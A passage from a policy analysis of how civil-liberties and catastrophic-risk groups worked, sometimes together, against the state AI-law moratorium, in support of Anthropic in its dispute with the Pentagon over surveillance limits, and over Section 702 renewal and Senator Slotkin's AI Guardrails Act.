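Since Democrats were expected to vote against the moratorium, the outcome depended on a few Republicans. Most accounts credit conservatives with persuading them. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes weeks of pressure from Republican governors, lawmakers and think tanks who wanted to protect states' rights and distrusted large technology companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed the moratorium, called "the animus surrounding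 Big Tech" the differentiating factor.

Republican staff and lobbyists gave Nguyen a simpler explanation, that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek, FLI's head of government affairs, largely endorsed the two men's account, even though FLI could have claimed some of the credit. But Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had changed her mind. Davis's own figure of 9,000 contacts comes to at most about 170 for each Republican senator, enough for an office to notice but hardly enough to explain the result alone.

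Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) gives more credit to the wider campaign, including unions, religious organisations, and children's and consumer groups. That campaign probably did help. The governors' letter gave Republicans a way to oppose the provision without opposing Trump, and LawAI's analysis gave Blackburn a specific reason to doubt the deal. She cared about child safety and artists' rights, but apparently less about algorithmic discrimination.

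It is difficult to credit the moratorium's defeat to cooperation between civil-liberties and catastrophic-risk groups in particular. A letter from EPIC, Encode, Greenpeace and the service employees' union was unlikely to persuade Senators Blackburn or Paul. Encode's work with children's groups and state legislators was better suited to persuading them. If the two communities had sent only separate letters, the Senate would probably still have removed the moratorium.

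Concern about catastrophe also played a small part in the public argument, and catastrophic-risk groups won mostly by helping to make other people's arguments. Greene came close to warning of catastrophe when she wrote that nobody could tell what AI would be able to do within a decade, according to the Associated Press. So did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was advancing so quickly, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

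### The defence bill and the executive order

The administration tried again in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, which proposed withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. Demand Progress and its allies had already written to Trump on 23 July that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium".

In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans wanted to put preemption in the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the idea and called for "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Preemption was more likely to pass in the defence bill than in a standalone bill because few members want to vote against military funding. On 19 November more than 250 organisations wrote to Congress to oppose the plan (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025).

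Republican leaders left preemption out of the final text of the defence bill in early December. Scalise said the bill was not the "best place" for it, and Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) describes opposition from prominent Trump supporters, state lawmakers and attorneys general. The influential coalition again extended well beyond civil-liberties advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers. Congress did not vote on the proposal this time, so we can't tell how many members would have supported it.

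On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and directed other agencies to look for ways to withhold grants from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. It also directed officials to propose to Congress a national framework that would preempt many state laws but not those on child safety.

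A coalition of civil-rights organisations replied the next day with a statement accusing Trump of trying to undermine states' ability to protect residents from AI (Lawyers' Committee, 2025). The coalition presented the statement as a civil-rights response, so it is better evidence of separate opposition than of an alliance with catastrophic-risk groups.

The White House also pressured individual states. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that a Utah child-safety advocate blamed a White House memo for the failure of an AI bill there. Florida's House speaker, who agreed with the White House on state AI laws, refused to bring up a bill the state Senate had passed. Federal officials could thus discourage new laws in Republican states without winning a vote in Congress or a case in court.

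### How far the cooperation went

The two communities' cooperation on the moratorium did not clearly go beyond joint letters. Encode went a step further, to shared sponsorship, with Common Sense Media and other children's groups, but those partners were not civil-liberties organisations. Neither community had to give anything up for the other, because the same clause threatened both Illinois's hiring law and New York's RAISE Act, and opposing it protected both.

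Cruz's compromise could have tested the wider coalition because it included an exemption for children's groups. They could have accepted it and left laws on hiring and frontier models subject to the moratorium. They refused, but they also thought the exemption would not work, so their refusal is weak evidence of their loyalty to the rest of the coalition.

A better-drafted exemption would be harder to reject. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to preempt some state AI laws in exchange for supporting bills on children's online safety and deepfakes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Blackburn was leading the talks.

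The advocates also differed on what they would accept from Congress. ARI signed the letter of 25 June, which rejected every version of the moratorium. Less than three weeks earlier, Haykel had written in ARI's white paper that federal preemption was "not necessarily harmful" and could reduce costs for small companies. These positions are compatible as long as Congress offers no rules of its own. But the letter's signatories asked for federal protections that states would remain free to exceed, while Haykel's argument would allow accepting federal protections in exchange for limits on state laws.

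## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance

In early 2026, civil-liberties groups defended Anthropic in court after a dispute over a defence contract. The company had refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no other American company had received, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether the designation was legal.

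### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without human approval. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, worked under these limits without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

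That autumn the department asked for new terms that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law was not written for this, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly reliable model.

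### How AI turns scattered data into profiles

Much of the surveillance that civil-liberties groups fear is already legal. US agencies can buy personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, a practice known as the data broker loophole. A contract that allowed every lawful use could therefore let them analyse that data with Claude.

Suppose an agency buys a list of phone locations with no names attached. Where a phone is at night and during working hours probably shows where its owner lives and works, and public records may supply the name. Its other locations may show which church, clinic or political meeting the owner attends. Purchases and social media posts can reveal the owner's debts, friends and opinions. Each record reveals little by itself. An investigator could do all of this without AI, but the work is slow, so an agency would normally do it only for people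 it already had some reason to investigate.

AI removes most of that practical limit. If an analyst needs two hours to compile a profile, a million profiles would take 2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 analysts. If a model could compile each one for a dollar, the same job would cost $1 million. These figures are invented, but a government could easily afford ten times that price. A model can also interpret messy text, such as private messages, that older software handled badly.

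The ACLU and CDT stressed this change in the use of bulk data in their court brief supporting Anthropic. The change is a good reason to doubt that "lawful" is a sufficient limit, because American surveillance law mostly controls how agencies collect particular kinds of records and does much less to restrict what they may infer by combining them.

### The deadline and the penalties

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government force companies to supply what the country's defence needs. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good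 conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

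Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because two laws were involved. Judge Rita Lin in California received its challenges to the 27 February announcements and to the designation under Section 3252, a defence procurement law. Challenges to actions under Section 4713, which covers procurement across the government, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin temporarily blocked the penalties on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's choice of AI "during an active military conflict".

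### The government's case

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News. Hegseth objected to decisions by "unelected tech executives", almost the same phrase the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used in its 2023 pause letter. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It could therefore see Anthropic's restrictions as giving a supplier a veto without preventing anything the Pentagon had planned.

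Another worry was that a commander under attack would not have time to ask Anthropic for permission. Michael said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, although Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

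Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts should review national-security decisions but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

These are good reasons to buy another company's model, which the department was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with, but they are much weaker reasons to treat Anthropic as a possible saboteur. The department first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down in the middle of an operation, but it stopped relying on this after Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The department then argued that Anthropic could secretly tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier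 than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

The government's own behaviour also casts doubt on its fears. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying a product that he soon called a security risk. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model by April.

### Why the two courts disagreed

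Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one.

| Question | Judge Lin, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Which actions did the court review? | The designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic | Exclusion from the department's supply chain |
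| Why did the government act? | Mainly because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had notice first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The disagreement stems partly from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin took this to mean hidden attacks, which are unlike an open argument about contract terms. Section 4713 has a similar list but applies to anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

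CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something, which made Anthropic's motives irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, believing Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling lets officials treat a supplier's openly stated licence terms as a security risk.

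Henderson's reading seems more natural, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. The majority's reading has some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

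The courts also reviewed different actions. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was the easiest to strike down, because the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. The D.C. Circuit considered only the narrower exclusion and said judges owe the department more deference on national security.

On the question of notice, Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own 18 August decision about Hesai, a firm the department had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court held that a company should normally be able to respond before the government labels it a threat. However, Section 4713 expressly lets the department postpone notice for urgent national security reasons.

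None of this fully explains why the courts disagreed about free speech, since both judged much the same events. Lin relied on the four-page memo justifying the designation, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found instead that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Both motives were probably present. The refusal could explain why the department stopped buying Claude, but it does not explain why housing and nuclear-safety regulators had to stop using it too.

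For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Anthropic out of the department's contracts, even as a subcontractor. Lin's judgment protects the company's dealings with other agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

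The government appealed against Lin's temporary order on 2 April. That month the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit finished its case. Lin's August judgment replaced the temporary order, so the government would normally have to appeal against that judgment too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the appeal against the temporary order as ongoing in October.

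### What Anthropic's supporters argued

Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations. They could all oppose the penalties without agreeing about AI. Tim Hwang and Sam Roland of the Foundation for American Innovation, for example, relied on procurement law. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, they argue that Section 4713 defines risk in technical terms, and that the wider law it belongs to favors reducing risks over outright bans.

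Three of the briefs bear most directly on the relationship between the two communities:

| Brief | Main argument | Closest community |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU and CDT | AI changes what the government can do with bulk data | Civil liberties |
| FIRE, EFF, Cato and two others | The penalties violate free speech | Civil liberties |
| Employees of OpenAI and Google | Surveillance, unreliable weapons and the need for open debate about risk | Concerns of both |

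The ACLU–CDT brief addresses the surveillance itself, which gives people a reason to care about the dispute even if they have no sympathy for Anthropic. The free-speech brief could apply equally to a company that the government punished for a different opinion. That made it easier to assemble an alliance that included the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the libertarian Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

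Lin also quotes a brief from 38 employees of large AI companies, who signed as individuals. Some worked for OpenAI, which had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The employees feared that the penalties would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could lead to "catastrophic misuse". Their brief came closest to combining the concerns of civil-liberties advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers.

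No major catastrophic-risk organisation joined the civil-liberties groups supporting Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* does not list FLI, the Center for AI Safety, Encode or the Secure AI Project among the supporters. None of the four filed a brief in California before Lin's March order, and there is no public sign that they coordinated with the groups that did. The case is therefore evidence of civil-liberties groups defending a developer that worries about catastrophic risk, not of cooperation between the two communities.

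The absence of catastrophic-risk groups is a little surprising, since Encode had already filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and knew how to take part in a case like this. The groups may not have wanted to look like allies of a company they were trying to regulate, or they may have thought the case already had enough supporters.

Catastrophic-risk researchers had a stake in the outcome. The D.C. Circuit mentioned Claude's refusal to help make biological and chemical weapons as another example of the limits Anthropic builds in. If a supplier's motives are irrelevant, officials could treat a safety limit as a supply chain risk, just as they could a limit on surveillance. They would still have to show that it interfered with the department's work, and a refusal to help make biological weapons is less likely to do so than a limit on intelligence analysis.

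### Privacy that depends on a company

EFF supported Anthropic in court but argued that people's privacy should not depend on a company's choices. The facts of the dispute support that argument. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was only a contract term. The company could not enforce it technically and could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned of a violation.

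The department could also switch suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that it had many others who had never raised such concerns. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he had an interest in criticizing a competitor. If even one capable supplier accepts surveillance, another's refusal protects people only until the department switches.

Anthropic's limit was also narrower than most privacy advocates would want, because it protected Americans but allowed some intelligence collection on foreigners. A company can also abandon its own policy at any time, as Anthropic showed when it gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations.

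EFF and the government agree that a company should not have the final say. The government wants officials to decide within existing law, while EFF wants stronger law that would bind officials and every supplier. Catastrophic-risk groups could easily accept EFF's reasoning, because they have long said that voluntary promises from AI companies are not enough. After the designation, advocates sent Congress a series of letters about surveillance.

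Anthropic's refusal still gave privacy advocates a concrete example to show lawmakers, because it revealed publicly that the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law. EFF could defend Anthropic's right to refuse and, without contradiction, regard the refusal as a poor substitute for a statute.

### How far the free-speech argument reaches

The free-speech argument could cause disagreement between the two communities later. Lin decided the case on the narrow form of the argument, that the government may not punish a company for criticising it. In the broad form, a developer's decisions about what its model will say or refuse are themselves protected expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. A demand to remove Claude's restrictions would then be an attempt to make Anthropic say something it doesn't believe. Lin did not decide Anthropic's wider claims that the government had discriminated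 against its speech based on content or viewpoint.

The narrow form does not threaten the disclosure laws that catastrophic-risk groups have worked for. California's SB 53, for example, requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, regardless of what the developer has said about the governor. The broad form might threaten these laws, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak.

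*X.AI v. Bonta* shows how this could happen. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. Among other objections, xAI says the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak. If building a model is like editing a newspaper, requiring a developer to describe its training data begins to look like requiring an editor to explain where the articles came from.

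EFF could accept the broad argument in Anthropic's case and still reject xAI's. Forcing a developer to change a model's answers affects what the model says to every user, while requiring a summary of its training data does not change the model. Courts are also more lenient when the government requires sellers to disclose plain facts about a product. The contents of training data are mostly a matter of fact, so AB 2013 should be fairly easy to defend on this ground, unless it demands so much detail that it becomes a serious burden.

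Safety frameworks are harder to defend in the same way. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably gone too far when it made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech, because this required them to give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against a law that makes it explain what counts as a catastrophic risk and how much risk is acceptable. California could reply that a framework describes what the company does to test and secure its product.

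Civil-liberties groups do not have to side with the developer in such a case. CDT said in 2024 that it could accept compulsory disclosure narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment, and Anthropic supported SB 53. But the more firmly EFF and its allies establish that a model's design is expression, the more carefully lawmakers will have to write the next disclosure law, and the easier it will be for a developer less willing to disclose to challenge that law.

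## The 2026 fight over Section 702 and military AI

While Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over surveillance, Congress had two chances to write limits into law. Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, was due to expire that spring, and lawmakers would soon write the defence bill for 2027. Several catastrophic-risk groups joined civil-liberties groups in the campaign over Section 702. They did not join them again on the defence bill, although one senator had written a proposal that addressed concerns of both communities.

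### How Section 702 reaches Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the National Security Agency choose a foreigner outside the United States, such as a suspected arms dealer, and make an American company hand over the messages to and from that person's account. A special court reviews the rules for the whole programme, normally once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. The government may not target an American this way, but if an American emails the arms dealer, the government gets that email too.

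The messages go into databases that the FBI and other agencies can search. An FBI agent can enter an American's name or email address and read the results without a warrant. Civil-liberties groups call this a backdoor search, because the agent would have needed a court's permission to collect the American's messages directly. Defenders of the programme reply that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, and that agents often can't show probable cause early in an investigation, when a search may be most useful.

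These searches have a poor record. EPIC's *45-day Extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), a joint letter to Congress, lists improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, members of Congress, journalists, and protesters on the left and right. Congress tightened the FBI's internal controls in 2024, but the signatories say the FBI then ran some searches through an "advanced filter function" and wrongly treated them as exempt from the new rules. That makes it hard to argue that internal controls are enough.

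People with family abroad are especially likely to appear in the databases. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) gives the example of Xiaoxing Xi, an Asian American academic whose messages the government allegedly searched. FBI agents arrested Xi at home and held his wife and daughters at gunpoint. The Justice Department eventually dropped the case.

### From a prayer app to an AI system

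The data broker loophole is a separate problem that mostly involves other laws. The Stored Communications Act, which limits what phone and cloud companies may give the government, does not cover a typical data broker.

The Leadership Conference cites a 2020 report that the Department of Defense bought location data to track people who used Muslim prayer and dating apps. Data of this kind can get from a phone to an AI system in four steps:

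1. A user lets a prayer app read the phone's location so that it can work out prayer times.
2. Code from a data company, which the app's developer has included for a fee, sends that company the phone's coordinates and an identifying number.
3. The company sells the records to a broker or contractor, which combines them with data from other apps and sells access to an agency.
4. The agency loads the records into an AI system, and an analyst asks which phones were at a certain mosque on Friday and where each of them spent the night.

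There is no public evidence that the Pentagon took the fourth step with the prayer-app data. But the *New York Times* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was requiring AI companies to allow analysis of "commercial bulk data on Americans", including location and web browsing records. Other agencies have similar data or tools. FBI director Kash Patel acknowledged that month that the bureau buys location data. The Department of Homeland Security has bought AI tools from Palantir and Babel Street that combine online monitoring with visa records to assess whether foreigners are a threat.

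The Supreme Court has held that people can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in location records that a company collects, and the Leadership Conference says the court reinforced this in *Chatrie v. United States*. That supports the argument against the loophole but doesn't settle it. *Chatrie* concerned records that the government had demanded from a company, so an agency can still argue that buying data on the open market is not a search.

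### The letter of 19 March

Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, brought the two communities together in a letter, *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (Demand Progress, 2026). Its 133 signatories included the ACLU, EPIC, CDT and the Brennan Center, as well as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, a newer group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI.

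The signatories asked the leaders of Congress not to renew Section 702 until Congress had closed the data broker loophole. Closing it would require agencies to get a court's approval before buying information about people in the United States that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The signatories did not specifically ask for a warrant requirement for backdoor searches, which privacy advocates have wanted for years. Leaving this out may have made the letter easier for AI groups to sign, since AI makes the biggest difference in analyzing bulk data.

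Closing the loophole would mean amending the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the Stored Communications Act, so the signatories were using Section 702's deadline to seek a change to a different law. They had some grounds for optimism, since the House had passed a bill in 2024 to close the loophole and Montana had unanimously closed it for state agencies in 2025.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic let the signatories present this old proposal as an urgent question about AI. They did not name Anthropic, but they described the department's demand for bulk data and said it was "a mere contract dispute away" from making purchased data far more invasive. They also said the department already seemed to have an agreement with one of the largest AI companies, presumably OpenAI, that allowed any lawful use. Like EFF, they wanted a law to protect privacy, rather than a supplier's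 contract.

The organisers evidently valued the support of AI groups. Their press release, *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress to Oppose* (Demand Progress, 2026), put "AI" first in its headline and singled out eight signatories, including FLI but not the ACLU or EPIC. A lawmaker who saw FLI's name could infer that this was more than the usual privacy coalition.

This letter went further than the joint letters against the moratorium on state AI laws, because the signatories agreed on a specific remedy as well as an opponent. It is also a better example of catastrophic-risk groups helping with another group's priority than anything in the California campaigns. FLI asked Congress for a limit on police surveillance, although its main recommendations on the EU's AI Act in 2023 had included none.

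But civil-liberties groups and their allies in Congress had worked out the remedy years earlier, so FLI and Encode only had to endorse it. Requiring a court order to buy location data also doesn't conflict with anything the two organizations want from AI companies. Their signatures show real agreement, but signing required little sacrifice.

### The letters that followed

Later letters asked for more, and fewer catastrophic-risk groups signed them.

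| Letter | What it asked for | Catastrophic-risk signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight, 19 March | Close the data broker loophole before any renewal | FLI, Encode, Alliance for Secure AI |
| Letter published by EPIC, 1 June | Close the loophole, require a court order for searches about Americans, and two other reforms | Alliance for Secure AI |
| Letter signed by Americans for Responsible Innovation | Close the loophole and require a warrant | None |
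| Leadership Conference, 18 August | Close the loophole and require a warrant | None |

One of the two other reforms in the June letter would undo a 2024 change in which Congress widened the range of businesses that must help with Section 702 surveillance. Lawmakers meant to cover one type of company, but that type was classified, so they wrote the provision broadly enough to cover many ordinary businesses. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the intelligence committee, promised to fix this, but Congress still hasn't. The other reform would give independent lawyers a larger role before the surveillance court, which otherwise hears mostly from the government.

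EFF, which had not signed in March, signed the June letter, while FLI and Encode did not. Little can be inferred from this, because the letter commented on detailed surveillance bills only 11 days before a deadline, and an AI organisation could easily have had nothing to add or missed the invitation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was not on the March list, but it signed a later letter with the Brennan Center, CDT, EPIC, Demand Progress and others. ARI's announcement, *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI* (Rocco), puts the number of groups at 14 but names 15. The signatories argued that AI would make privacy violations "harder to detect, easier to scale". ARI belongs to neither the civil-liberties community nor the catastrophic-risk community, so its signature does not make this a joint letter from the two.

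The August letter came from 20 civil-rights and civil-liberties organisations and focused on the surveillance of Black, immigrant and Muslim communities. It may have been meant only for organisations of that kind.

### How Section 702 expired

House Speaker Mike Johnson had planned a quick vote in March to renew Section 702 without reforms. Congress could not agree on a long renewal that spring. According to the June letter, there were three main proposals:

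- an 18-month extension with no changes
- a five-year renewal that would have made it easier to use FISA evidence against Americans in court
- a three-year renewal, which the House passed, with a "warrant requirement" that only restated existing law

The signatories blamed congressional leaders for refusing, as in earlier renewals, to allow votes on real reforms. Congress settled for a 45-day extension, which expired on 12 June.

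Before it did, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator and political loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against moving ahead with another extension. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined the Democrats in voting no, and that John Fetterman was the only Democrat to vote yes. The Republicans included Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, who had also opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Their main objection was the lack of a warrant requirement. Mike Lee of Utah wrote, "No warrant to protect Americans? No FISA."

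House leaders then planned their own last-minute vote on an extension. CBS News warned in *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) that the uproar over Pulte could cause it to fail. No extension passed in time, and Section 702 lapsed.

The lapse had limited effect. The surveillance court had recently recertified the programme, and its orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027, Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The data broker loophole also stayed open, because agencies do not need Section 702 to buy data. The coalition had helped block renewal but had not got what it had asked for in return.

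### How much the coalition mattered

The dispute over Pulte probably did more than the letters to stop the June extension. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate. If that threshold applied, the motion would have had only 54 votes even with all seven Republican rebels behind it, so Democrats' votes were decisive. Democrats had opposed an extension since Trump announced his choice of Pulte, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026).

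The collapse in Democratic support for the law that Sledge describes turned out to be temporary. Warner did not vote to advance the extension in June, but by November he was pressing for a renewal. That change is what one would expect if he objected to the person running the agencies but was content with the law.

Pulte's appointment only partly explains the trouble over renewal, which began before the dispute over him came to a head in June. The failures earlier in the spring had more to do with the long argument over warrants. Civil-liberties groups helped keep that argument alive, and the coalition's letters gave sympathetic members a reason to refuse a renewal without reforms. A letter from 133 mostly progressive organisations is less likely to have influenced Lee or Paul, who have wanted limits on surveillance for years.

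The effect of the catastrophic-risk groups is even harder to find. They joined late, when the main supporters and proposals were already in place. They may have helped persuade lawmakers that AI had changed what purchased data could reveal, but the senators who blocked the extension cited warrants and Pulte as their reasons.

Public opinion was probably on the coalition's side, though most of the evidence comes from an interested party. In a poll that Demand Progress released, 12% of voters wanted Congress to renew Section 702 without reforms, 37% wanted significant reforms first, and 37% did not want Congress to renew it at all.

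### The attempt to renew it before January

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the new Congress will sit in January 2027. The surveillance court's orders run out about ten weeks later. Supporters of Section 702 therefore had a reason to hurry. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted to attach a renewal to the defence bill before the old Congress finished.

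Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act before January. He said a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Himes, who is in line to chair the committee in the new Congress, was trying to settle the matter before his own party had a majority. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, opposed a renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

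On 12 November advocacy groups urged Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill and other must-pass bills, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026). Opponents of federal preemption had made much the same request a year earlier.

The negotiated text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. None of its nine divisions is devoted to Section 702, but the list of divisions does not rule out a short extension within the intelligence authorisation act or "Other Matters". If this Congress ends without a renewal, the privacy groups will start 2027 in a stronger position than they had in March, because supporters of Section 702 will face a deadline on the collection itself and will need votes from a Congress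 more open to reform.

### Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act

Closing the data broker loophole would limit what data agencies can buy. Another approach is to limit how they use AI, wherever the data came from. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, proposed such limits for the Department of Defense on 17 March, two days before the coalition's letter. In *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), she said Congress should set limits at the Pentagon first.

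The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon and from using autonomous weapons to kill without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The secretary of defense could waive the limit on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but only after certifying that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job.

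The limit on surveillance had no waiver. It would stop the department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The department would need a reason specific to each person, so it could not profile everyone in a purchased database to see who looked suspicious. The ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", including data from brokers and messages collected under Section 702. It would also protect foreigners living in the United States, whom Anthropic's contract terms did not mention.

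The wording still has several gaps:

- A "legal basis" is not a warrant, and no judge would have to approve it.
- The department could not use AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, so it might escape that ban by giving a second purpose.
- The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security would be free to carry on, though the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, would not.

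Even with these gaps, Slotkin's bill would have made both limits Anthropic insisted on binding on the department, whichever company's model it used. It also combined a central concern of civil-liberties groups with two of the catastrophic-risk community's, nuclear weapons and machines that kill without human control. But AIP's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors.

### What the committees did with it

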